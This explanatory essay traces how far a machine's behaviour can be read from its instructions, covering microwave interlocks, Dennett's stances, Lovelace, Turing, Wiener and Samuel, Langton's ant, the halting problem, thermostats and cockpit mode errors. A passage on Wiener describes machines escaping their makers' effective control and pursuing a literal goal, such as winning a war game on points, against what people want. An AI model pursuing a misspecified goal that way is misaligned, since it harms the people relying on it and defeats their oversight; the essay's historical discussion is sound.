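# Reading a machine's behaviour from its instructions, and where this fails for autonomous systems

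## How a simple machine's behaviour can be read from its instructions

People often explain what a computer did by saying that it did what it was told. This assumes that someone who knows a machine's instructions can work out from them what it will do next and why it did what it just did. An instruction here is anything a person gives a machine to determine what it does, such as a line of code, a setting, a command or a request in ordinary language. The assumption mostly holds for household appliances, but it often fails for autonomous systems, which select their own actions based on what they sense or are told, without a person choosing each one. Legibility is a common word for how easily an observer can tell what a machine is doing, why, and what it will do next.

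A microwave oven's behaviour is easy to read from its instructions. A simplified oven heats only if the door is closed, the timer is above zero and someone has pressed start. These three yes-or-no conditions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases, and the oven heats only in the case where all three are met.

| Door closed? | Timer above zero? | Start pressed? | Oven heats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
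| yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | no | no | no |

Someone with this table can predict the oven's next action by finding the row that matches its current state and reading the last column. They can also explain its last action. If the oven was heating at noon, the door was closed, there was time on the timer and someone had pressed start, because only that row ends in "yes". They can also work out what would have happened if the door had been open by changing that entry and finding the matching row, which shows that the oven would have been off.

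Even here, predicting an action is different from explaining one. Each row gives exactly one action, so anyone who knows the row can predict what the oven will do. But seven rows end in "no", so a cook who finds the oven off knows only that at least one condition failed. A single change would start the oven in only three of those rows. In the other four, the cook may close the door, see nothing happen and wrongly conclude that the door had nothing to do with it.

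### State and input

The oven can respond to the fact that someone has pressed start only if it has stored that fact. A machine's state is everything stored in it at a given moment that affects what it does next. *DIT635* (2020), an exercise from a university course on software verification, asks students to complete a model of an oven controller with four variables: the door (open or closed), the button (none, start or stop), a timer running from 0 to 999 seconds, and whether the oven is cooking. These variables have 2 × 3 × 1,000 × 2 = 12,000 combinations, which the eight-row table compresses by ignoring differences such as 40 versus 41 seconds left.

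Machines of this kind have a general form:

next state = f(state, input)

action = g(state, input)

In the oven, the state is the timer reading and whether the oven is cooking, and the input is the door and the button. The functions f and g are the fixed rules. If they always give the same result for the same state and input, the machine is deterministic. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had a similar idea, which he called a determinate machine. According to *W. Ross Ashby's An Introduction to Cybernetics Notes*, it behaves like a "closed single-valued transformation", meaning that every state has one successor, which is always another state of the same machine. Ashby's definition covers a machine left to itself, while the two equations also include what people and its surroundings do to it.

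Predicting what a machine will do requires knowing its current state as well as its rules and the input, because the same input can have different effects in different states. In the *DIT635* model, if someone presses stop when the timer shows 30 seconds, the timer goes to 29 if the oven is cooking and to 0 if it is idle.

Each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of cases. An oven that also senses whether there is food inside has sixteen. Twenty conditions give about a million cases, and a hundred give 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer checking a billion cases a second would need roughly 40 trillion years for a hundred conditions.

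A huge table can still be easy to understand if a short rule describes it, such as "heat only if all hundred conditions hold". One line of formal logic in *DIT635* states that whenever the door is open, the oven is not cooking at the next step, whatever the other conditions are. Software can check such a line against the whole model. Behaviour becomes harder to read when rules interact so that no short statement gives the answer, and somebody has to work through the steps.

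Short statements also need careful reading. The line about the door allows one step of cooking after the door opens, and the model's timer counts in seconds. The US safety standard for real ovens is stricter. According to *Microwave Ovens*, a consumer page from the US Food and Drug Administration, two independent interlocks must stop the microwaves the moment the latch releases or the door opens.

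### When "it did what it was told" is an explanation

The phrase works as an explanation of a machine's action under four conditions:

1. An explicit instruction covers the case.
2. The machine carries the instruction out faithfully.
3. The observer knows the instruction, the state and the input.
4. The consequences are short enough to work out.

The oven model meets the coverage requirement almost by construction, because its cooking rule ends with a catch-all line that sets cooking to off whenever no earlier line applies. This line determines what the machine does even in situations its designer never imagined, though it does not guarantee a good result. Coverage also does not extend to what happens after the machine has acted. The FDA has received reports of serious scalds from water heated in a clean cup with nothing added, where it can pass its boiling point without appearing to boil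 and then erupt when someone picks up the cup. The oven's instructions explain the heating, but explaining the scald also requires some physics.

Whether a machine follows its instructions depends on its hardware. An oven's circuit detects the door only through a switch, so a finger pressing the switch could have the same effect as closing the door. The US regulation, reproduced in the eCFR (the online edition of federal rules), therefore requires at least one interlock that neither a part of the human body nor an object with a straight insertable length of 10 centimetres can operate. The FDA standard also requires a monitor that shuts the oven down if an interlock fails.

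These protections can fail as well. *Incident of Open Door Microwave Oven Operation Caused by a Loose Connector*, a letter to manufacturers by Robert Britain of the FDA's radiological health bureau, describes an oven in which a bare connector had slipped off its terminal and become welded to the one beside it. The neighbouring terminal drew power from the input line through the timer, so the new path bypassed every safety interlock and the oven would run with its door open. The weld had in effect deleted the door column from the table and left the timer in place. The oven still behaved regularly, but its behaviour no longer matched the written table. The manufacturer checked more than 2,500 unsold ovens, and the bureau concluded that the incident was isolated.

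Other causes had the same effect. The FDA's March 1980 letter *Open Door Operation of Microwave Ovens as a Result of Oven Miswiring* concerned three ovens that had run with the door open on customers' premises because of wiring errors. Edwin Miller, also of the FDA, told manufacturers about a laboratory worker who had used a household oven to heat corrosive chemicals. The fumes damaged both interlock switches and the monitor switch, and all three failed in the unsafe direction. None of these events could be found by reading the oven's instructions.

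A machine can follow its instructions exactly and still be unpredictable to an observer who does not know them. Suppose someone opens an oven's door halfway through cooking and then closes it. In the example design in StateWORKS's *Finite State Machine*, cooking continues. Under the requirements in *DIT635*, the oven stays off until someone presses start with the door closed. An observer who does not know which design the oven uses cannot predict what it will do. People can mispredict even a thermostat if they misunderstand its rule.

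Autonomous systems can fail to meet several of the conditions at once. A sidewalk delivery robot may stop at an obstacle that isn't mentioned in its code, because of sensor readings that the pedestrian behind it cannot see. An AI agent is an autonomous system, built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and can use software tools. It may receive a one-sentence request that specifies almost none of those steps.

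### Who is trying to read the machine

How much of a machine's behaviour a person can read from its instructions depends on their role. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield and colleagues, 2021) described a draft standard on transparency for autonomous systems, which the engineering association IEEE has since published as IEEE 7001-2021 (IEEE SA, *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*). The draft listed five groups with a claim to information: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Designers are not on the list because they are among those who have to supply the information. Four observers are enough for discussing how behaviour is read from instructions: the designer, operator, bystander and investigator. A certifier with access to the source code is in much the same position as a designer, and lawyers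 depend heavily on what investigators find.

The designer of a microwave oven knows all its rules but not what is on the timer in a particular kitchen. The operator knows what she pressed, can see the display, and knows the rules roughly from the manual or from habit. A bystander only sees a light and hears a hum, which may not be enough to tell what even a simple appliance is doing. The FDA has received reports of microwave ovens that appear to stay on with the door open. It warns that consumers who see this cannot be sure that no microwaves are coming out, and advises them to stop using the oven.

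An investigator who arrives afterwards can take the machine apart, which the others usually cannot, but the machine's state and input at the time are lost unless something preserved them. In the loose-connector case, he could still find the weld. If the wire had come free again, he might have found an oven that worked perfectly.

These observers also need different things. A bystander mostly needs a short prediction, such as whether the machine will stop. An investigator needs an explanation, and an operator needs both. Winfield and colleagues distinguished the two when they considered what a care robot should be able to tell the person it looks after. The person might ask "why did you do that?" or, at what they considered a higher level of explainability, "what would you do if I fell down?" Answers to the second kind of question let the user build a mental model, a working idea of how the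 robot behaves that she can use to predict it. In 2021 they judged that both abilities were beyond the state of the art in robotics. For an oven, the eight-row table is enough to answer either kind of question.

### Three stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard account of how people predict what a thing will do, depending on how much they know about how it works. He distinguished three stances.

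A person taking the physical stance predicts from the object's actual condition and the laws of nature, for example that a computer will not answer because it isn't plugged in. A person taking the design stance predicts from what the thing was built to do, assuming its parts work, for example that a typewriter's bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin. A person taking the intentional stance treats the thing as having beliefs and goals and predicts that it will do what is rational given them. Dennett's example was a chess computer, whose opponent looks for the computer's best available move and expects it to make that move.

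"It did what it was told" belongs to the design stance. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* (Schellen and Wykowska, 2019) describes that stance as well suited to systems with input-output rules, such as an industrial machine on which certain button presses correspond to certain operations. The oven is the same sort of machine. The welded connector calls for the physical stance, which Dennett argued is the only one from which anyone can predict a malfunction, unless someone has designed the malfunction in. He thought people were free to switch stances as their purposes changed. For example, a chess computer's opponent takes the intentional stance toward it, someone redesigning it takes the design stance, and a repairman takes the physical stance.

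A complete program does not guarantee that anyone can read a machine's behaviour from it. A chess computer's program has explicit instructions for every case, and when the computer is in working order, it executes them step by step, so every move follows from the program. Yet Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess computers had become too complex for even their own designers to view from the design stance. Working out the moves from the program would take a person too long.

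The intentional stance gives the opponent predictions that are useful but, in Dennett's word, "precarious". They assume that the program's design is close to optimal, so a weakness in it can make them wrong without warning. They also fail if the opponent is wrong about the machine's goals or information, if those do not determine a single best move, or if the opponent is worse than the machine at finding that move. The last problem is now normal in chess, where a club player facing a modern program can be very confident of losing but cannot predict its next move.

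Dennett held that someone who speaks of the computer's "information-store and goal-specifications" will make the same predictions as someone who speaks of its beliefs and desires. He did not claim that it really has beliefs. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, used this point to criticise researchers in their own field. They argued that whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, and which mental states people ascribe to them are separate questions, and that answering them does not settle whether the ascription helps anyone predict what a robot will do. Ascribing a desire to a thermostat adds nothing, because "it wants the room at 73 degrees" predicts no more than the plain rule does, but ascribing beliefs and desires to a chess computer may be a person's only way to predict its moves. Where robots fall between these two cases was, in their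 view, still largely untested, although many experiments had by then shown that people do take the intentional stance towards them.

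## Whether a computer does only what it is told

"It did what it was told" can be true of a machine, such as a chess computer, and still be little help to someone trying to predict it. People who use the phrase may mean any of three things:

1. The instructions caused everything the machine did.
2. Someone who knew the instructions could have foreseen everything it did.
3. Whoever gave the instructions intended everything it did.

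For a working microwave oven, all three claims are close enough to true that nobody needs to separate them. For more complicated machines, one claim can be true while another is false. In much of the long dispute over the slogan, one side defends the claim about causes while the other attacks the claim about foresight.

### Lovelace and Turing

People usually trace the slogan to Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. To guard against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, she wrote in Note G that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later paraphrases added the word "only" to the second remark.

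Lovelace thought that someone could know the engine's operations without knowing their results. In Note F she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, provided someone knew which operations to use. Her example was the elimination of nine unknowns from ten equations, where by her count three operation cards, used repeatedly, could replace 330. She also noted that astronomers disagreed about the Moon. Of about 295 coefficients describing irregularities in its motion, fourteen had different signs in different calculations, and only 101 agreed exactly. She expected the engine to remove the errors of computation that commonly caused such discrepancies. The engine would be useful for such problems because people could not foresee the answers. She also allowed that someone might invent formulas arbitrarily and obtain results that nobody would otherwise have thought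 of, although she expected this to be little more than "a kind of philosophical amusement".

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) treated Lovelace's remark as one of nine objections to the idea that machines can think. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machines she knew of gave her no reason to believe a machine could think for itself, but did not show that this was impossible. Turing added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer. With enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could mimic any machine that moves through distinct states, so if one of those could originate something, the engine could too.

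He thought a better version of the objection was that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he calculated in a hurry. He might assume that the voltage was the same at two points in a circuit, forget the assumption, and be startled by the result. He thought that people who deny machines can surprise anyone are making a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians. They assume that a mind sees all of a fact's consequences as soon as it learns the fact. But someone can know every rule of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

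Turing also described the reverse problem of working out a machine's instructions from its behaviour. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. He was arguing against the idea that observation would always reveal a machine's rules within a reasonable time, for which he suggested a thousand years. Someone who sees only what a machine does may therefore be unable to predict its behaviour, even if its program is short and never changes.

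Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, argues that Turing replaced Lovelace's point about originality with one about surprise. In *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* (2021), she points out that Lovelace's notes never mention surprise, and that a pretension to originate something is neither necessary nor sufficient for surprising someone. A rainbow can astonish a person although nobody was trying to be original. In an earlier paper, *Can 'Digital Computers' Be Surprised by Us?* (2017), she called Turing's surprises trivial because they came entirely from his own failed calculations. She contrasted them with the 37th move in a game of Go played by the program AlphaGo. As she explained in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), the move was one of many the rules allowed, but no expert had anticipated its value, and it made experts reconsider their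 understanding of the game. She still thought Lovelace was right about the learning machines of 2021. To originate something, in her sense, a machine would have to interpret the expectations people share and challenge them in a way people could understand.

Delacroix is right that surprising and originating are different, though Turing presented surprise as a variant of the objection and answered the remark about originating separately. But the surprises she calls trivial matter a great deal to someone trying to read a machine's behaviour from its instructions. A pedestrian can still mispredict a delivery robot even if the only reason is that working out its behaviour would take too long.

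### Wiener and Samuel

The dispute resumed in 1960, after computers had begun to learn, when the journal *Science* published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), entirely rejected the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He objected especially to a conclusion people drew from this view, that a machine made by humans must always remain open to human interference.

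His main evidence was the game of checkers, or draughts. The simplest game-playing program of the kind he described gives fixed numerical weights to such things as pieces gained and freedom of movement, adds them up for each legal move and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also goes back over the record of past games from time to time, looks for the weights that best match the games it won, and carries on with those. A simplified version with two features might use this formula:

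score = a × (pieces gained) + b × (mobility gained)

Suppose one move wins a piece but loses three units of mobility, while another wins no piece and gains one unit. If the weight on pieces, a, is 6 and the weight on mobility, b, is 1, the capture scores 6 − 3 = 3 and the other move scores 1, so the program captures. If learning reduces a to 3, the capture scores 0 and the program plays the other move. The programmer wrote the formula and the procedure for adjusting a, but did not choose the value 3.

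According to Wiener, checkers programs of this sort could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He concluded that they escaped their maker's "completely effective control" and showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known of these programs, had put the figure at 8 or 10 hours of machine play in his 1959 paper. Samuel supplied the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that people thought mattered, without knowing how much each one mattered or even whether it helped or hurt the player.

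Although the program beat its programmer, Samuel's later paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported that it still could not outplay checkers masters. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* notes that people came to exaggerate its single win over a player named Robert Nealey in 1962. Wiener's argument does not depend on mastery, because a programmer who could foresee every reply would have a good chance of steering the game away from the ones that beat him. In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener later asked whether a creator can play a significant game against his own creature. He observed that an omniscient being would find checkers as settled as tic-tac-toe, while for people it was still a real contest. This is close to Turing's point, since foresight depends on how much the observer can work out as well as on what the rules imply.

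Wiener conceded that people may, in principle, be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build sooner or later, but he worried that the understanding might come too late to be useful. A driver who knows how the brakes work will still hit the wall if they react too late. Even simple operations become hard to follow at a computer's speed. If a machine performs a million steps per second, someone checking one step per second would need about eleven and a half days to check one second of its work. An operator who cannot keep up may not know when to use the off switch, even if it works.

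Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and produces only what has been put in, except when it occasionally malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to show, he said, are either specified in advance by the programmer or derived from those by rules the programmer also specified. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

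Samuel's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks a checkers program wants something of its own, and Wiener had invited it by comparing intelligent machines to a clever slave who ends up dominating his master. But Wiener's stories about genies and magic brooms were about orders carried out literally. The broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" nearly drowns the boy by doing exactly what he ordered. A machine without a will is also no slower or easier to follow, so Samuel's reply does not answer the argument about time.

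### What causes the machine's actions

Samuel's argument was strongest on causes, and Wiener hardly disagreed with him there. The program only carried out instructions, including the instructions for changing its weights. Samuel's exception for malfunctions corresponds to Turing's earlier distinction between errors of functioning, in which a fault makes the machine depart from its design, and errors of conclusion, in which a machine that works perfectly produces something false. Only an abstract machine is free of errors of functioning, because its definition excludes them. The oven that ran with its door open because of a welded connector had an error of functioning.

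Instructions are also never the whole cause of what a computer does. The weights in a learning checkers program depend on the games it has played, so two copies that have faced different opponents could choose different moves in the same position. The claim that a computer does only what it is told remains true if every past game counts as something people "put in", but that includes a great deal of material that nobody chose for its effect on any particular move. For modern trained models, "put in" would have to cover much more of this material, because most of what determines their behaviour comes from data.

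### A program with two rules

Learning is not the only thing that can defeat foresight. Langton's ant, which the computer scientist Christopher Langton devised in the 1980s, is a program that anyone can memorise. The "ant" is a marker on an endless grid of squares, all of them white at the start. At each step it follows one of two rules:

- On a white square, turn right, change the square to black and move forward one square.
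- On a black square, turn left, change the square to white and move forward one square.

Suppose the ant starts facing north. It finds white squares on its first four steps, so it turns right four times, leaves a two-by-two block of black squares and returns to where it began. Its starting square is now black, so on the fifth step the ant turns left, makes it white again and heads west. For the first few hundred steps the patterns are simple and often symmetrical. They then become irregular and stay that way until roughly step 10,000, when the ant settles into a sequence of 104 steps that it repeats forever. Each repetition moves it two squares diagonally, and the trail it leaves is called the highway.

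Any single step of the ant is as easy to read as the oven's behaviour. If you can see the colour of the square under the ant, you can predict its next turn, and if you have just seen it turn right, you know that the square behind it was white. The rules cause every step, and nothing about them is hidden or random. Yet people found the highway by running the program, and nobody has found a way to deduce it from the two rules.

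Once the ant is on the highway, it becomes easy to predict again. By step 1,000,000 it will have completed about 9,500 repetitions and moved about 19,000 squares along each axis. This prediction relies on an observed regularity, as predictions of tides or habits do. The ant has ended up on the highway from every finite starting pattern of black squares that people have tried and followed for long enough, but nobody has proved that it always will.

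### What no general method can decide

Two mathematical results limit how far software can work out the consequences of a program when people cannot see them for themselves. The first concerns the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop or run forever. No single method gives the right answer in every case. The proof goes back to work that Turing published in 1936.

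Suppose someone has written a checker that always correctly determines whether a program will stop on a given input. She can use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program as its input. Contrary runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text, and then does the opposite. Now she gives Contrary its own text. If the checker outputs "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if it outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

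Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack. For example, no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "fire". If a program's own printing commands are removed and a final line that prints "fire" is added, the altered program prints the word only if the original would have stopped. A perfect checker for "fire" would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has.

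Both results rule out any single method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. Software can completely check a model as small as the oven controller's, and it can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps. Other tools handle many programs correctly and return "unknown" for the rest.

The two theorems strictly apply only to idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a program running on it without outside input must either stop or eventually return to an earlier state and loop. This is of limited practical use, because even a small memory allows far too many states to check one by one.

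A proof can also establish things that running the program never could. Langton's ant, for instance, can never stay inside a finite region. If it did, there would be only so many combinations of colours, position and direction, so one would eventually recur, and the ant would then repeat the same loop of squares forever. Consider the rightmost square in the top row of that loop. The ant turns at every step, so its moves alternate between horizontal and vertical. The squares it visits also alternate between two sets, like the colours of a chessboard, so it always enters a given square along the same axis.

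If the ant enters this corner square horizontally, it must come from the left and leave downwards, which is a right turn. But the visit changes the square's colour, so next time the ant turns left and leaves upwards, out of the loop. If it enters vertically, it must come from below and leave to the left, and next time it leaves to the right, again out of the loop. Both cases contradict the assumption, so the ant eventually leaves any finite region. The argument works for every starting pattern, including ones nobody has run.

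The halting problem is therefore a poor reason to say that nobody can know what a program will do, because engineers can choose to write programs whose important properties they can prove. The halting problem is also different from the obstacle Turing and Wiener described. A checkers program always finishes choosing its move, but its programmer can still fail to predict the move.

### Whether anyone intended it

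The claim that someone intended everything the machine did is the weakest of the three. Samuel intended his program to win and to adjust its weights in a certain way. He could not have intended a particular move in the sense of choosing it, because the move depended on weights he did not know. He could call it a "subsidiary" intention, but if an intention is anything that follows from the programmer's rules, then "he intended the move" only means that his instructions caused it.

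Wiener gave an example in which this difference bankrupts a factory owner. The owner programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity, and by the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, he has an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy. The factory followed his instruction, but the result was not what he wanted. Wiener made the same point about a machine that learns to fight from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive. Wiener wrote that people who cannot interrupt a machine in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

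Careful drafting reduces this gap but is unlikely to close it. Turing thought it impossible to write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights. A driver who knows to stop at red and go at green still has to decide what to do if a fault shows both at once, and stopping may cause another problem later. Turing was writing about people, but a programmer faces the same difficulty. A catch-all line like the oven's can cover a case she never considered, but she cannot have had an intention about that case.

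Samuel never accepted Wiener's view of the dangers. In comments written for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified. It was too early to consider the matter settled, at least for machines that learn, because learning was still not noticeable in AI systems in general, as Samuel (1983) complained two years later in the draft of a talk, *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*. Unsigned notes on some of Wiener's articles from the 1950s, stored among Samuel's computer files under the title *Comments on [53i], [53j], and [54c]* (1984), are more generous, suggesting that either some of Wiener's concerns were unnecessary or his warnings had helped to prevent the trouble.

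Wiener and Samuel did agree about where the fault lies. In 1952 Wiener had written that the dangers of machines did not come from an independent will and were only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel quoted this in 1981 and called the conclusion still valid. That endorsement is missing from the draft he had saved a day earlier, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. In his 1983 talk he described computers as "obedient servants" that would learn if people told them how. Both men were making a claim about who should answer for a machine, and some courts have since adopted the slogan in much the same sense. The claim could be true of the bottle factory even if nobody, including the owner, could have predicted the bankruptcy from the instruction.

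## Hidden settings and modes in thermostats and cockpits

A machine can also surprise users who misunderstand its rules, or who know the rules but not which setting is active. Researchers have found both problems in home thermostats and airliner cockpits.

### Two theories of the thermostat

An ordinary thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough. The furnace runs at a single rate, so the setting affects how long it runs but not how much heat it gives off per minute.

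Many people think a higher thermostat setting makes the furnace produce heat faster, much as opening a tap further makes water flow faster. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, calls this the valve theory. He drew on interviews with 30 Michigan households about energy use and longer interviews with 12 people about heating, and found two "folk theories", meaning shared ideas that people pick up from everyday life. People with the other one, the feedback theory, think of the thermostat as an automatic switch, which is roughly correct.

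The two theories predict different results when someone comes home to a cold house and turns the dial up high. Suppose the house is at 58°F, the owner wants 68°F, and the furnace warms it by 5°F an hour. The house will take two hours to reach 68°F whether she sets the dial to 68 or 85. The higher setting only matters afterwards, when the furnace keeps running and the house gets too hot. Someone who holds the valve theory expects the house to reach 68°F sooner at the higher setting.

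Kempton's clearest example of the valve theory was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties who compared the thermostat to a car's gas pedal. Bill thought a house stayed at a steady temperature because someone had found the setting at which the heat coming in matched the heat escaping. He remembered hearing his parents' furnace turn itself on and off at night, which doesn't fit this theory, but decided they must have had a more sophisticated model. Seven months later he told Kempton he had forgotten this idea and probably gone back to using his thermostat as before.

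Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. Two of his 12 informants held it in full and at least three held part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62% of the residents questioned thought that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house faster. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, 24% to 46% said they would turn a thermostat past the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers asked them first. These samples are small and differ from one another, so the estimate is rough.

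It is also hard to infer someone's theory from how they use the dial. Kempton had hourly records from 26 houses in New Jersey, including one where somebody seemed to adjust the thermostat at least once an hour whenever anyone was awake. He attributed this to the valve theory, but he had not interviewed the residents and acknowledged that a family disagreement about the temperature could produce the same pattern. Some people leave little or no behaviour to interpret. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* used a year of records from 47 care-home flats and classed 24.5% of households as making little or no use of their heating controls.

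The valve theory is wrong about the mechanism, but Kempton found that it often gives useful advice:

| Question | Feedback theory | Valve theory | What Kempton concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a very high setting make the furnace heat faster? | no | yes | No, although a person coming in from the cold may feel warm sooner if the air is briefly hotter than usual |
| Should people turn the dial up in colder weather? | no | yes | Often yes, because some rooms get colder than the rest of the house |
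| Does a lower setting use less fuel? | no direct prediction | yes | Yes, because a cooler house loses less heat |

One woman told Kempton that her husband thought turning the heat down at night saved nothing, because the furnace had to work so hard to warm the house again. He understood the thermostat but overlooked the heat that a house loses all night if it is kept warm.

### A thermostat that learns a schedule

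An ordinary thermostat shows its setting on the dial. The Nest, which went on sale in 2011, also stored a heating and cooling schedule that it built from its users' adjustments. It produced the first version in about a week and then kept revising it. If its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours, a feature called Auto-Away changed the temperature to save energy.

Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households, and participants in ten of them also kept diaries for three weeks. Most liked the Nest thermostat overall, especially its design and the ability to control it from a phone, but they struggled with its learning. A software developer could not tell how many adjustments the Nest needed, whether hourly changes would disrupt its learning, or what happened when several people in the house changed the temperature.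 An interaction designer did not know whether it had finished learning. Users could look at the schedule, but the manufacturer had not published details of how the Nest produced it from their adjustments.

One man turned the temperature down for his visiting pregnant daughter, who disliked the heat. He complained that the Nest then treated this as a daily preference. In terms of the equations for a simple machine, his input changed both the next action and the stored state, so it would also affect days after she left. The Nest also had no information about why he made the change.

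Another man was working at home when the temperature rose to about 80°F because Auto-Away had turned on. He switched the feature off, but still walked past the thermostat once an hour for six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later he found that the air conditioner had been cooling an empty home all day. He regretted switching Auto-Away off, but left it off because he expected the same mistake again.

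Several participants coped by deleting odd changes from the schedule, writing their own, or checking the record of when the heating and cooling had run. One erased everything the Nest had learned and limited himself to three adjustments a day, so that it would have less to learn. Yang and Newman listed nine people who thought the learning worked well enough, many of whom had regular routines, and eight who thought it worked badly. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away sometimes failed to turn on when everyone was out, which wasted energy.

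The study cannot show how common these problems were, and it covers only the first version of the product. But its participants were mostly well-off, technically skilled and interested in new devices, and 18 of the 19 main users were men. Inexperience with technology is therefore unlikely to explain their trouble working out what the thermostat was doing.

### How modes change what a pilot's input does

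A flight management system is a set of computers that can fly an airliner along a planned route. Pilots can type in a whole route, with altitudes and speeds, on a keyboard unit with a small screen. They can also set a single target, such as an altitude, with knobs on a separate panel and then choose a mode for reaching it. A mode is a setting that changes how the machine responds to the same input. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) noted that pilots had at least five ways to change altitude.

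On one airliner, pilots used the same display to enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle, and the active mode determined which one the aircraft followed. A vertical speed of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same on the display as an angle of 2.5 degrees. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses only about 620 feet per minute, a quarter of the other rate. Entering a number that is right for one mode while the machine is in another is a mode error.

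The mode can also change without a command from the pilot. Sometimes this is routine, as when the aircraft reaches its target altitude and the system switches to holding it. In other cases the system changes mode to protect the aircraft:

1. The pilot selects vertical speed mode and sets a rate of climb.
2. The climb is too steep for the aircraft to keep its speed up.
3. When the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the system switches to another mode, called level change, to keep the speed safe.
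4. The rate of climb may then change sharply, although the pilot has not touched the controls since setting it.

The aircraft follows fixed rules at every step, so someone who knows the rules and sees the mode change can explain what it did. A pilot who misses the change will still expect the aircraft to climb at the rate they set.

Old instructions can cause surprises too. One pilot told Sarter and Woods that air traffic control had instructed the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did so but left 31,000 feet in the computer as the cruising altitude. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started descending, it stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. After the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer brought the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which triggered an air traffic control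 alert.

### The crash at Bangalore

Sarter and Woods also described a mode change that contributed to the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. The aircraft had entered a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the system controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, ignoring any altitude limits the pilots have programmed.

Pilots could enter open descent in at least three ways. They could select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob, pull the speed knob while in a mode called expedite, or select a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off at the altitude they had chosen earlier. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot at Bangalore selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the earlier one and so was already levelling off. This started open descent immediately, without the pilot pulling the altitude knob.

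With the engines at idle, the aircraft could hold its target speed only by descending too fast. The crew discovered what had happened only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover, and the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway.

Sarter and Woods inferred that the pilot had not realised how close he was to the earlier altitude, and so may not have expected or looked for a mode change. Their account relies on an article in *Aviation Week* rather than the official inquiry, but the rules they describe show how a pilot could start the wrong descent with an input that would have been harmless a few hundred feet higher.

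### What pilots understood

Earl Wiener, a researcher at the University of Miami, surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757 in the 1980s. About 55% of those with more than a year's experience on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% that it had modes and features they did not understand. He summed up pilots' most common questions as "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

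Wiener (1989) reported that pilots were generally enthusiastic about flying the new aircraft but had mixed feelings about the effect on workload and errors. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener wrote that the equipment worked "as advertised" but created opportunities for new and more serious human errors. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, later added "How did I get into this mode?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" to Wiener's list. They used the term "automation surprise" for situations in which the crew is surprised by something the automation does or fails to do.

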